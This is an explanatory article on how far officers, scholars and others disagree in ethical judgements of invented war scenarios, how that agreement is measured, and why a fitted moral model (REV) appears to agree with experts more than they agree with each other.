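# Disagreement in ethical judgements of military scenarios, and what it means for moral models

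## What do people judge in a military scenario, and how is their agreement measured?

A military scenario is a short description of a situation in war that a person reads and judges ethically. Researchers have put such scenarios to officers, lawyers, philosophers and members of the public. Some want to know how people think about killing in war. Others need human verdicts to fit a moral model, which is a formula or program that takes a described situation and returns an ethical verdict. Both kinds of researcher face the difficulty that people often disagree about the same scenario. How large the disagreement appears depends on the readers' principles, but also on how the researcher asks the question and which statistic is used to analyse the answers.

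*A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making* (Reed, Petty and colleagues, 2016) describes a border dispute between two invented countries, Green and Purple. Purple troops have seized a village in a province that Green controls. Green has two options, both certain to work. It can retake the village with a ground assault, which would cause about 700 civilian and 65 military casualties, or it can bomb the Purple base that supplies those troops from across the border. Purple has evacuated the civilians around the base, so the air strike would harm none of them, but it would cause about 5,000 combatant casualties, mostly Purple.

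Readers can understand the scenario correctly and still disagree about it. One who only counts casualties will choose the assault, while one who thinks that soldiers are fair targets and villagers are not will choose the air strike. Someone else may prefer the assault because both countries have nuclear weapons and Purple will probably see the air strike as an escalation, though this reason is more a forecast than a moral principle. Half of the expected civilian casualties are Green's own citizens, which will matter to anyone who believes a government owes more to its own people than to strangers.

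### The principles

Most of the vocabulary for such arguments comes from just war theory, a tradition of justifying some wars while limiting how armies fight them. Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) points out that, under this theory, a war with the best overall outcome can still be wrong if it lacks a just cause.

Distinction, which philosophers usually call discrimination, is the rule that an armed force may attack combatants but may not target civilians. It does not forbid all harm to civilians. For example, gunners who shell an ammunition dump and kill a farmer in the next field have not targeted the farmer. Reed and colleagues use a wider principle, civilian non-maleficence, under which commanders should avoid any harm to civilians, and above all intentional harm. The ground assault violates this wider principle but not distinction, provided that Green's soldiers aim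 at Purple's soldiers.

Reed and colleagues use "necessity" broadly, to mean that an action is militarily needed and that attempts at a peaceful solution have failed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, the philosopher Seth Lazar gives a narrower sense for single acts in war, in which an act must use the least harmful means that will achieve its aim. If I can stop an attacker by knocking her out, killing her is unnecessary, even though her death would not have been too great a harm to inflict to save my life.

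That last clause is a judgement of proportionality, the principle that harm must not be excessive for the good it achieves. Lazar argues that proportionality and necessity weigh the same things and differ only in what they compare. To judge proportionality, one compares an action with letting the threat run its course, and to judge necessity, one compares it with the other available ways of stopping the threat. On this account, the border scenario is largely a question of necessity, because both actions recapture the village and the reader must say which does less harm. Lazar would weight the harms rather than simply count them, partly by whether the attacker intends or merely foresees them, and people can disagree about each weight.

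The legal rule on proportionality in attack is much narrower than the moral principle. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Harm to soldiers is not part of the test. The test depends on what the attackers could expect at the time, and it does not simply compare numbers of deaths. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, a guide to the legal meanings of proportionality, gives the example of an attack that kills six combatants and seven civilians, which the rule does not automatically forbid. The guide separates this rule from proportionality in self-defence, which limits a state to the force it needs to stop or repel an armed attack.

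These meanings lead to different answers in the border scenario. Under the law of attack, the 5,000 soldiers do not count against the air strike. But Reed and colleagues class the strike as the option that violates proportionality, because they define the principle as a ban on damage far greater than the aggressor caused. A military lawyer and a philosopher could therefore make opposite choices and both give proportionality as their reason.

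Even people who accept the legal definition can disagree, because the law gives no formula for "excessive". *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Laurent Gisel's report on a 2016 meeting of experts convened by the Red Cross and Université Laval, collects examples from military manuals. Most are easy to judge: bombing a refugee camp because the refugees knit socks for soldiers, for instance, is disproportionate. Destroying a church steeple that a sniper is using may or may not be disproportionate. Some of the experts at the meeting had seen militaries give radically different answers to the same hypothetical case, while others stressed how much common training brings allies' answers closer together.

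Prospect of success is the principle that one should not inflict harm for a lost cause. Lazar treats it as a step towards judging proportionality. Pointless harm is hard to justify, but if defeat would be terrible enough, even a small chance of victory may justify fighting.

### Two theories of who may kill whom

Traditional just war theory, best known from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), tries to give a moral basis to something close to existing international law. As Lazar's *Just War Theory* (2017) reconstructs the argument, everyone starts with a right to life, and outside the most extreme emergencies an act of war is legitimate only if its victims have lost or surrendered that right. Combatants have done so because they threaten other people and have let themselves be made dangerous, but civilians have not. Soldiers on both sides are therefore equally permitted to fight,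 whatever their cause, as long as they follow the principles of distinction, necessity and proportionality. A traditionalist can judge the border scenario without asking who has the better claim to the province.

Revisionist just war theory, whose leading figure is Jeff McMahan, rejects the first step, because a person who shoots back at a murderer poses a threat but forfeits nothing by it. Revisionists argue that people lose the right to life by being responsible for a wrongful threat, so soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have no equal moral right to kill those who resist them. The same reasoning weakens the case for civilian immunity, since taxpayers, voters and munitions workers also contribute to unjust wars. Lazar argues that requiring a high degree of responsibility would make many soldiers immune, while requiring a low degree would make many civilians targets. Most revisionists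 would still leave the laws of war roughly as they are, because they see no better rules that states would accept. A revisionist who reads the border scenario needs to know whose cause is just, but the text describes only a Purple incursion into a disputed province with a mixed population, so the reader has to fill in the rest.

### Four ways of asking

Every scenario leaves things out, partly on purpose. Reed and colleagues based theirs on real conflicts but named the countries after randomly chosen colours, excluding red and blue, so that loyalties would not sway the answers. Lazar sees the appeal of such abstraction but notes that simplified cases tend to leave out the uncertainty and fear under which people make decisions in war.

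In the simplest format, the researcher offers two actions and asks which is ethically preferable. Reed and colleagues did this with five graded answers, from one action being "clearly" preferable, through neither, to the other being clearly preferable. This format shows how people rank the options under pressure, and can reveal that two judges rank them in opposite order, but it doesn't show whether a judge finds either action acceptable. For example, a pacifist and a general may both choose an air strike even though it horrifies the pacifist. People may also choose the same action for different reasons, since the two actions usually differ in several ways at once. The middle answer is ambiguous too, because it may mean that the options are equally bad or that the respondent could not decide.

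Asking people to rate one action, either with a yes or no or on a scale, shows where they draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable, but they may be imagining different events. Blank, Corn and Jensen, in Just Security's *Surveying Proportionality*, criticised two public surveys that gave respondents only a target and a civilian death toll and asked for a yes or no. The surveys left out whether troops were already under fire, what other weapons were available and whether the civilians would have moved on by evening. Most commanders, they argue, would respond by asking for more information. Their objection is strong against anyone who reads the results as a finding about what the law permits. It is weaker against a researcher who only wants to compare groups, since all the groups read the same text, although officers and civilians may well fill in the missing details differently. Scales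 add a further ambiguity, because one person's 4 out of 5 may express the same view as another person's 3.

A researcher can also fix the target and ask how many civilian deaths the attack could permissibly cause, at most. The answers are numbers, so they show how much two people disagree. But each answer combines two judgements that the experts in Gisel's report keep separate: how much the military advantage is worth, and how much civilian harm an advantage of that value can justify. Two people who weigh civilian lives identically may still give different numbers. One may answer 50 because they expect the death of an enemy commander to cripple his unit, while the other answers 5 because they expect a deputy to take over within the hour. The format also requires a number from people who think the question shouldn't be answered with one.

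In a conjoint experiment, the researcher creates many versions of a case by randomly varying several features, such as the number of civilians at risk, the chance of success and which side started the war. Each respondent judges a few versions. Because the features vary at random, the researcher can estimate how much a feature affects judgements by comparing the average verdict with and without it. This works well for testing sensitivity to relevant factors, which Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, in *Unreliable protection*, count as a mark of reliable judgement alongside convergence and resistance to bias. However, it doesn't reliably show whether two particular people agree, since they may never see the same case. An average effect near zero could mean that nobody cares who started the war, or that half the respondents become stricter with the aggressor's soldiers and the other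 half more lenient.

### Counting agreement

The most direct measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons in which two judges give the same verdict on the same scenario. The rate depends on which answers the researcher counts as the same. Reed and colleagues ignored how strongly a judge favoured an option, so they counted "clearly" and "somewhat" in favour of the air strike as agreement. They also counted two answers of "neither" as agreement.

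An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing the chance agreement, the rate that random answering would produce. With two equally likely answers, it is 50 per cent. Reed and colleagues group five answers into three verdicts, which a random respondent gives with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Two such respondents agree with probability 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4², or 36 per cent. Reed and colleagues report agreement as a statistic called gamma, which is agreements minus disagreements, divided by their sum. As they use it, gamma rescales the agreement rate to run from −1 to 1, so zero means agreement half of the time. Their simulated random respondents scored −0.27 against the experts, an agreement rate of about 36 per cent, so a negative gamma in this setting can still be better than chance.

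Chance-corrected measures compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The table below shows invented data for four judges choosing between a ground assault (G) and an air strike (A) in ten scenarios.

| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | G | G | G | G | G | A | A | A | A | A |
| Ben | G | G | G | G | A | G | A | A | A | A |
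| Carla | G | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Dan | A | G | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |

Ana and Ben agree in eight scenarios out of ten. So do Carla and Dan. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two judges, takes the observed agreement rate, subtracts the chance agreement and divides by the most that the judges could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The chance term is calculated from how often each judge chooses each option. Ana and Ben each choose the assault half of the time, so chance alone would give them an agreement rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and their kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. Carla and Dan each choose it one time in ten, so chance would give them 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. This is slightly more than their actual rate of 0.8, so their kappa is −0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by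 chance. Carla and Dan both favour the air strike in nearly every scenario, but their kappa is negative because they never choose the assault in the same one. When verdicts are this lopsided, a reader needs both the raw agreement rate and kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of judges, and it copes with missing answers. It works from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

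On average, any two of the four judges disagree on one scenario in three. The forty answers contain 12 G and 28 A, so two answers drawn at random would differ about 43 per cent of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.33 / 0.43, or about 0.23, which is modest given that the judges agree two times out of three. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point scale, answers of 1 and 5 count as a larger disagreement than answers of 3 and 4.

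When the answers are numbers, such as a maximum number of civilian deaths, exact matches are rare, so researchers describe the spread. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers, from the point below which a quarter of them lie to the point above which a quarter lie. Suppose, again with invented figures, that seven judges in group X name 8, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 and 12 deaths, and seven in group Y name 0, 1, 4, 10, 12, 18 and 25. Both groups have an average and a median of 10. A researcher who compared only the averages would report that the groups agree, although one member of Y would permit no civilian deaths and another would permit 25. The interquartile ranges differ, at 9 to 11 in X and 1 to 18 in Y. If the last judge in Y had answered 1,000 instead of 25, the average would have risen to 149, but the median and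 interquartile range would not have changed.

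## How far did officers, scholars and others agree on the same six war scenarios?

The border dispute is one of six scenarios that Reed and colleagues put to 141 people in an online survey. Of the respondents, 51 had a military background, 35 had a background in the humanities or a related profession, and 55 had neither. The researchers wanted expert verdicts to calibrate Relative Ethical Violation (REV), a moral model that ranks actions by the weighted principles they violate. The experts agreed with one another only slightly more often than they agreed with random answers.

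### The scenarios

The REV model uses four principles: civilian non-maleficence, necessity, proportionality and prospect of success. The researchers wrote six scenarios, one for each possible pair of principles, in which the two principles conflict.

| Scenario | Historical basis | One option, and the principle it violates | The other option, and the principle it violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental warfare | US submarine campaign against Japan, 1945 | End a submarine blockade: civilian non-maleficence | Continue the blockade: necessity |
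| The border encroachment | India and Pakistan's dispute over Kashmir | Ground assault: civilian non-maleficence | Air strike: proportionality |
| Stabilization | US operations in Afghanistan | Urban sweep: civilian non-maleficence | Continue rural patrols: prospect of success |
| The archipelago | Sinking of the *General Belgrano*, Falklands War, 1982 | Sink an escorting warship: necessity | Sink a transport: proportionality |
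| Last-ditch offensive | Battle of the Bulge, 1944–45 | Surrender unconditionally: necessity | Launch a counter-offensive: prospect of success |
| Merchant ship crew recovery | Seizure of the SS *Mayaguez*, 1975 | Military recovery operation: proportionality | Seize a ship and negotiate: prospect of success |

Respondents were not shown which principle each option was supposed to violate, and some of the labels would have surprised them. For instance, unconditional surrender is classed as a violation of necessity, which is odd because the researchers define necessity as a condition on military action. Respondents had to pick an answer even if they saw quite different principles at stake, so a split over a scenario doesn't show that they weighed the two intended principles differently.

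The full text of the border scenario shows how much respondents were told. They played a military decision-maker for Green. Besides the casualty forecasts for the two options, they learned that Green and Purple had been skirmishing for three years, with about 2,500 combatant casualties on each side. The Purple force had overrun a small Green observation post and would not let the villagers leave. Its attack had also destroyed a Green cultural site and a facility that supplied civilians with essential utilities.

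The ground assault is expected to cause 65 military casualties, 25 of them Green's own, and 700 civilian casualties, including about 350 Purple immigrants, who are not hostile. It would also destroy two Green cultural sites that Purple has seized. The air strike on the heavily defended Purple base would cause 5,000 combatant casualties, about as many as both sides have suffered in three years of skirmishes. It would also damage or destroy 10 historical landmarks and 5 utility facilities. The text does not separate the dead from the wounded, so respondents had to guess how many people would die.

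Respondents then chose one of the five graded answers, "given only the information above". The software shuffled the scenarios, the options and the colours that served as country names. Respondents averaged about 17 and a half minutes for all six scenarios, or roughly three minutes per scenario.

### The respondents

Reed and colleagues found their experts mainly through contacts. They wrote to colleagues, people at Redstone Arsenal (an army post near their university in Huntsville, Alabama), and faculty at their own and other universities, and asked them to forward the survey. They contacted more than 1,000 people directly, and others got the survey from someone else, so the 141 who answered were a small, self-selected minority. Of those who gave personal details, 7 per cent lived outside the United States and 18 per cent, or about 20 people, had combat experience.

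Respondents classified their own expertise by choosing one of three descriptions, even if, like an army chaplain, they fitted two. The military description covered government civilians and anyone with training or experience from military service, so the group was not limited to serving officers. The humanities description covered people with advanced degrees in philosophy, psychology, political science, sociology, history and related fields, as well as religious leaders, counsellors and social workers. The published results do not separate philosophers from the rest of this group, so they cannot show how people trained in ethics judge these scenarios.

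Among those who reported their education, bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees were each spread roughly evenly across the three groups, so the non-experts were not a sample of the public either. If they answered much like the experts, similar schooling may partly explain why.

### The agreement rates

Reed and colleagues report each group's agreement with the experts as a gamma. Adding 1 to the gamma and dividing by 2 gives an agreement rate, which the last column of the table shows. Each expert is compared only with the other experts.

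| Respondents | Number | Published gamma | Agreement rate with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military experts | 51 | −0.2455 | 37.7% |
| All experts | 86 | −0.2515 | 37.4% |
| Non-experts | 55 | −0.2589 | 37.1% |
| Humanities experts | 35 | −0.2603 | 37.0% |
| Random answers | 1,000 (simulated) | −0.2727 | 36.4% |

A member of the military group would agree with an expert in about 377 of 1,000 comparisons, and a random answer would agree in about 364. A score modelled on Cohen's kappa, with the random rate as chance agreement, is about 0.02 for the experts as a whole.

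Random answering scores so high because the five answers are grouped into three verdicts. A random answer has a 40 per cent chance of matching an expert who prefers the air strike, the same chance of matching one who prefers the assault, and a 20 per cent chance of matching one who answers "neither". If the experts had never answered "neither", random answering would have scored 40 per cent. Its actual score implies that they gave that answer about 18 per cent of the time. One respondent attributed a "general central tendency" in their own answers to struggling to balance ethics with experience and opinion.

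This suggests roughly how the experts divided. If 41 per cent of them chose one option in every scenario, 41 per cent chose the other and 18 per cent chose neither, two experts picked at random would agree about 37 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Reed and colleagues don't publish the split for each scenario, but their averages make a consensus on any of them unlikely. By the same arithmetic, no option in any scenario can have attracted more than about two-thirds of the experts.

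The researchers' way of counting agreement may overstate how deeply respondents disagreed. They chose gamma because the five answers have a natural order, but then ignored most of that order. They counted someone who found the air strike "somewhat" preferable as disagreeing equally with someone who answered "neither" and someone who found the assault "clearly" preferable. If most respondents chose the middle three answers, many of the disagreements were between people who found the choice close.

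Each group's agreement rate compares it with all the experts together, so the rates could be similar even if soldiers and scholars thought differently. In an invented example, 60 per cent of the military group prefer the assault and 22 per cent the air strike, while 16 per cent of the humanities group prefer the assault and 66 per cent the air strike. The other 18 per cent of each group answer "neither". The two groups lean in opposite directions, yet their agreement rates with the pooled experts would be about 37 and 36 per cent, within a percentage point of the real ones, because each group's agreement with its own members largely offsets its disagreement with the other group. Finding out whether the professions differ would require the answers to each scenario by group, or separate agreement rates within and between the groups.

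Pooling also favours the larger group. Military respondents made up 59 per cent of the experts, so each was compared mostly with other military respondents. If people in each profession agree slightly more with their own colleagues, the military group could rank highest without understanding ethics any better.

### The significance tests

Reed and colleagues conclude that experts outperformed non-experts, who outperformed random answering, and they say that statistical tests confirm this. But only the military group and the experts as a whole outperformed the non-experts. The humanities experts agreed with other experts slightly less often than the non-experts did, although the researchers' test found no significant difference between the two groups.

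The tests are a bigger problem. The researchers' software randomly split the 86 experts into two halves of 43, used one half as the standard, and compared everyone else with it, including the other experts. It did this 1,000 times, with a new random split each time, and the researchers treated these 1,000 splits as their sample. For each pair of neighbouring groups in the ranking, they calculated a P-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

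But every split reshuffles the same 86 experts' answers to the same six scenarios, so running 10,000 splits instead of 1,000 could make the P-values smaller without any new data. The tests show that the ranking does not depend on which experts were placed in which half. They provide little evidence about whether it would hold for 86 other experts or six other scenarios.

The researchers sampled the splits because 86 people can be halved in about 6.6 × 10²⁴ ways, far too many to try. But the average over all those splits is easy to calculate exactly, by comparing each respondent once with every expert other than themselves. The result would simply describe how these people answered, with no sampling error for a test to account for.

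The published P-values also seem to have been calculated from a sample even larger than the 1,000 splits. Two of them are given in full, 0.1699 and 0.1414, and the stated formula produces them only when the sample size is the number of observations instead of the number of splits. An observation is one respondent compared with the standard in one split, so there are 25,525 observations for the 51 military experts and 55,000 for the 55 non-experts.

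A rough recalculation that counts each person once, using the published averages and standard deviations, gives a P-value of about 0.3 for the gap between the military experts and the non-experts, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. For the gap between the military experts and random answering, the P-value is about 0.03. That gap may well be real, though it is small, and the calculation overstates its statistical significance by treating the military respondents' scores as independent when each respondent is also part of the standard for the others. Individuals differed far more than groups did. The standard deviation of the agreement rate was about 5 percentage points among the military experts and 7 among the non-experts, while the two groups' averages were less than 1 point apart.

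Researchers who compare learning algorithms have run into the same problem. Dietterich (1998) advised them never to use a t test based on several random splits of the data into training and test sets, because it was so likely to detect a difference where none existed. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, also objected that most such tests don't account for the variability due to the choice of training set. A t test over random splits of human experts has the same weakness, because it treats reshuffled data as new data.

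### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Reed and colleagues designed the scenarios to be hard. Each option violated a principle, and there was no third option, although one respondent commented that they could often see much better ones. Measuring expert disagreement this way is like measuring how often football referees disagree by showing them only the closest offside calls. We can learn a lot about close calls this way, but the overall rate of disagreement also depends on how common they are.

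Suppose that experts agree 95 per cent of the time on ordinary decisions and 37 per cent of the time on dilemmas like these six. If one military decision in ten is such a dilemma, they agree on about 89 per cent of all decisions. If half are, they agree on 66 per cent. The survey doesn't provide the agreement rate for ordinary decisions or the share of military decisions that are dilemmas.

Reed and colleagues report that their earlier study found much more consensus, and suggest that the difference may come from the carefully constructed dilemmas in the later survey. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* (Reed and Jones, 2013) describes the earlier study, which produced the Metric of Evil, a model that ranks military actions by their harmful consequences. The study drew on 35 experts, of whom 20 were army personnel and 15 were religious professionals or professors. The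 University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Metric of Evil* page gives a total of 50 human respondents, including non-experts, and describes the four historical cases as specially selected.

The explanation is plausible, but the two studies asked such different questions that comparing them cannot confirm it. In the earlier one, experts judged which side's actions were more evil, for example the United States' or the Taliban's in the war in Afghanistan, rather than choosing between two options open to the same commander. Some questions compared sides from different wars, such as the Cuban communists at the Bay of Pigs and the United States in Afghanistan. The questions named real sides, so loyalty could have produced some of the consensus. Some respondents also replaced the study's definition of evil with their own. Reed and Jones warn that their four cases and 35 experts do not support strong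 generalisations.

They also propose looking for paradigm cases, actions that experts tend to judge alike, which a model could use as fixed reference points for what is and isn't permissible. A survey that mixed such cases with dilemmas would show where experts begin to disagree.

Some evidence suggests that people would be far from full agreement even on simple questions. Reed and Jones cite a 2006 survey by a US military mental health team in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. In each group, 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. The respondents were reporting their attitudes while deployed in a war, not judging a described case after reflection, and the team had no earlier survey for comparison. But these questions are settled in just war theory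 and the law of war, and no one had designed them as dilemmas.

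## Why did a simple model agree with the experts more than they agreed with each other?

The experts in the six-scenario survey agreed with one another in 37.4 per cent of comparisons. The REV model, once fitted to their answers, agreed with them in 46.8 per cent, if its published gamma of −0.065 is converted in the same way. Any rule that gives the most common answer will agree with a divided panel more often than the panel's members agree with each other, even if the rule has nothing to do with ethics. Reed and colleagues, however, present the result as their main finding, that a simple formula can replicate the ethical trade-offs experts make.

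### The Metric of Evil

The REV model grew out of the earlier, harm-based Metric of Evil. As Reed and Jones set it out, the evil of an action is

E = Σ n^D × m^F × w

The sum runs over 27 kinds of harm, such as civilians killed, enemy soldiers wounded, cultural sites destroyed and treaties violated. For each kind, n is the amount of harm, m measures how intentional it is, and w is the weight of that kind. The program calculates E for two actions and labels the one with the lower score the lesser evil, or labels them equal if the scores are close.

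The exponents D and F are the same for every kind of harm. D sets how quickly the numbers add up. If D is 1, then 100 deaths count a hundred times as much as one death. If D is 0.5, the formula takes the square root, so 100 deaths count only ten times as much as one. F sets how much intention matters: the larger it is, the further intended harm outweighs harm that the attacker merely foresees. (The draft by Reed and Jones describes F the other way round, and in one sentence D as well, but the formula settles the matter.)

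The Metric's developers calibrated it by starting with guessed values and adjusting them step by step until no further change brought its results closer to the judgements of 35 experts on four historical cases. They reported two sets of weights. In the first, every kind of harm had to keep some weight, and civilian deaths received 30 per cent of the total, with D at 0.85. In the second, weights could fall to zero, and 24 of the 27 kinds of harm did. Civilian deaths then received 90 per cent of the total, and D was 0.5.

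The second version agreed more closely with the experts. Reed and Jones suggest that some of the consequences people consider relevant may skew ethical judgements. A simpler explanation is that the second search could also set weights to zero. It could therefore choose from every combination available to the first search and many more, so it should fit the same answers at least as well.

The nonzero weights are odd. Besides the 90 per cent for civilians killed, the fitted model gives 7 per cent to civilians captured or missing, 3 per cent to enemy soldiers captured or missing, and nothing to civilians wounded. The experts are unlikely to have cared about missing civilians but not about wounded ones. More probably, four cases were too few to estimate 27 weights separately. If the numbers of civilians killed and wounded rise and fall together from case to case, for instance, the model can account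 for both with a single weight.

Strangely, the value of D also makes the evil score depend on how deaths are grouped into operations. Suppose ten raids each kill ten civilians. Each raid scores the square root of 10, or about 3.2, before weighting, so together they score about 32. A single operation that kills the same 100 civilians scores 10. A planner could therefore cut the evil score by about two-thirds by treating the ten raids as one operation.

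When Reed and colleagues later refitted the Metric to the six-scenario survey, civilian casualties accounted for 51 per cent of the weight. The destruction of friendly utilities, which had no weight in the 90 per cent version, accounted for about 40 per cent, and intention mattered much less than before. The experts and the questions had changed too, so the two sets of weights need not match. But it is implausible that the experts cared almost as much about their own side's power stations as about civilians. Weights fitted to so few cases depend heavily on how the options in those cases happen to differ. Even after refitting, the Metric agreed with the experts only 37.8 per cent of the time, about as often as the military experts did.

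### The REV model

Reed and colleagues doubted that a count of harms could capture everything people weigh. One participant in the earlier study had asked how many casualties would be justified to promote democracy, communism or a warlord's power, and the Metric could not take such aims into account.

They therefore built the REV model on principles, which they chose by comparing four lists. These were the philosopher W. D. Ross's basic moral duties, a standard set of principles for doctors, a US guide to the law of armed conflict, and the just war doctrine in the Catholic Catechism. A principle scored one point for each of the first two lists that contained it and two points for each of the last two, which concern war. It needed four of the six possible points to enter the model. Civilian non-maleficence scored six, proportionality five, and necessity and prospect of success four each. Sparing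 combatants scored two and was left out, so soldiers' deaths enter the model only if someone decides that they make an action disproportionate.

An action's violation score is

V = Σ v × w

where v is the extent to which the action violates a principle and w is the weight of that principle. The model recommends the action with the lower score and answers "neither" if the scores are equal. (The decision rule printed in the article appears to have its sign reversed, since it would recommend the action with the higher score.)

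The researchers found the weights by trial and error. They first tried every combination of the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the four principles, which makes 625 combinations, and measured how well each one agreed with the experts over 300 random splits of the panel. They then tried about 100 small random variations on the best combination, with 1,000 splits each. The weights they settled on were:

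| Principle | Weight |
|---|---|
| Civilian non-maleficence | 1.00 |
| Necessity | 0.65 |
| Proportionality | 0.25 |
| Prospect of success | 0.00 |

In the border scenario, if a violation counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the ground assault scores 1 × 1.00 = 1.00 for harming civilians and the air strike scores 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 for disproportionate damage. The model recommends the air strike because its score is lower. The formula includes neither the casualty figures nor the risk of escalation. The assault would score 1.00 whether it harmed 7 civilians or 70,000, as long as the researchers still classed it as a violation.

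### Why the commonest answer wins

Suppose that a panel splits over a scenario, with a share p₁ choosing one action, p₂ the other and p₃ answering "neither". As in the calculation for random answers, two judges picked at random agree with probability

p₁² + p₂² + p₃²

A rule that always gives the most common answer agrees with a randomly picked judge with probability p_max, the largest share. This is never smaller than the sum above. If we write each square as p × p and replace one p with p_max, each term grows or stays the same, and the total becomes p_max × (p₁ + p₂ + p₃). The shares add up to 1, so this total is p_max.

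The two probabilities are equal only if the judges are unanimous or split evenly among the answers they give. Otherwise the commonest answer does better:

| Split among the judges | Two judges agree | The commonest answer agrees with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 75 : 25 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 95 : 5 | 90.5% | 95% |
| 47 : 35 : 18 | 37.6% | 47% |

The last row shows how the experts divided, on average, over the six scenarios, reconstructed from the results that Reed and colleagues report for different versions of the model. One version gave all four principles the same weight. Each option violates exactly one principle, so in this version the options always tie and the answer is always "neither". That answer matched the experts' 17.8 per cent of the time, which confirms the earlier estimate that about 18 per cent of their answers were "neither". The fitted model never produces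 a tie, so its 46.8 per cent agreement is the share of the experts' answers that went to the option it recommends. That leaves about 35 per cent for the other option.

If the experts had split 47:35:18 on every scenario, two of them would have agreed 37.6 per cent of the time. They actually agreed 37.4 per cent of the time. The two figures are this close partly because two small errors in the estimate nearly cancel. Treating all six splits as identical makes it slightly too low, and allowing an expert to be paired with themselves makes it slightly too high. Correcting for both suggests that the shares typically varied by only about 5 percentage points between scenarios.

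We can explain the model's nine-point lead without assuming that it has any ethical insight. An expert who happened to choose the same six options would have scored almost exactly as well. The average expert scored lower because 53 per cent of the experts' answers differed from the model's, and most of those answers were less common than the model's.

The University of Alabama in Huntsville's account of the Metric of Evil defines a rater's accuracy as how often the rater agrees with the experts. By that definition, a model can be more accurate than the experts only in the sense that it is more typical of them. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) draws a comparison with arithmetic. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody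 would call it good at mathematics.

Reed and colleagues defend the simplicity of their formula by citing the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that weighted sums of a few well-chosen factors can outperform human judges, even with random weights. One of Dawes's examples used university grades and test scores to predict how faculty would rate graduate students. Those ratings were a separate outcome against which a formula's predictions could be compared with a person's. The war survey lacks such an outcome because the judges' own answers are the standard. The equal-weights version of the formula also did far worse than random answering, at 17.8 against 36.4 per cent, because the design of the scenarios made equal weights produce many ties.

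### What six verdicts cannot show

When each option simply violates one principle, the model only compares two weights to see which is larger. Its recommendations therefore depend only on the order of the weights, and weights of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would produce the same six recommendations as the fitted ones. So the survey cannot show that necessity matters about two-thirds as much as protecting civilians, or proportionality a quarter as much, even though the fitted weights have those ratios.

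This also means that much of the calibration had no effect. Four weights can be ranked in 75 ways, including ties, so the 625 combinations in the first phase yield only 75 different sets of recommendations. Five of the combinations put the principles in the same order as the final weights, and the survey could not distinguish between them. In the second phase, any variation that kept the order left every recommendation unchanged, so any improvement it seemed to bring came from how the experts happened to be split between the two halves of the panel. That chance alone would shift the model's gamma by about 0.002 between runs, yet the researchers stopped searching only when improvements fell below 0.0001.

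Reed and colleagues nevertheless conclude that harm to civilians is important but not overwhelmingly dominant, because the other principles contributed too. This seems inconsistent with their own weights. The weight for civilians is 1.00, which is larger than the other three weights combined (0.90). If each principle is either violated or not, an action that violates civilian non-maleficence will always score worse than one that doesn't, even if the second violates every other principle. The fitted model therefore gives civilians absolute priority and uses the other principles only to choose between options that are equal on that one.

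The researchers tested a version in which civilian non-maleficence was the only principle, and it agreed with the experts just 31.1 per cent of the time. But three of the six scenarios have no conflict over civilians, so in those this version finds a tie and answers "neither", which few experts did. Its low score shows that people have opinions about wars even when no civilians are at stake, but it is weak evidence of how they weigh civilians against other things.

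The split in the experts' answers is better evidence. In the three scenarios with a conflict over civilians, the published scores imply that about 44 per cent of answers favoured the option that respected civilian non-maleficence and 38 per cent favoured the option that violated it, assuming "neither" was equally common in both halves of the survey. Many experts therefore either did not give the principle absolute priority or did not think that the option violated it. The weights do not show this because they describe only the more popular side.

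Prospect of success raises a similar problem. Reed and colleagues call it relatively irrelevant to the experts because its weight is zero, and they consider replacing it with another principle. But a weight of 0.24 would have produced the same recommendations. The survey shows at most that people ranked it below the other three. Testing whether it matters at all would require a scenario in which one option has no prospect of success and the other violates no principle, and the survey had none.

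The researchers also tested the model on the same scenarios and the same 86 experts that they had fitted it to. Splitting the experts into halves did not make the test fair, because the researchers had chosen the weights by their average performance over such splits. A fairer test would hide one scenario, rank the principles using the other five, and then predict the hidden one. This would work if the hidden scenario set civilians against proportionality, because the other five show that civilians rank above necessity and necessity above proportionality. But if it set civilians against necessity, the other five would not show which ranks higher. The same is true of any two neighbours in the ranking, so the test would give no prediction for three of the six scenarios.

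It also would not be surprising if a single ranking fitted all six scenarios by luck. If a coin toss had decided which option was more popular in each scenario, 24 of the 64 possible outcomes would fit some ranking of the four principles, a chance of three in eight.

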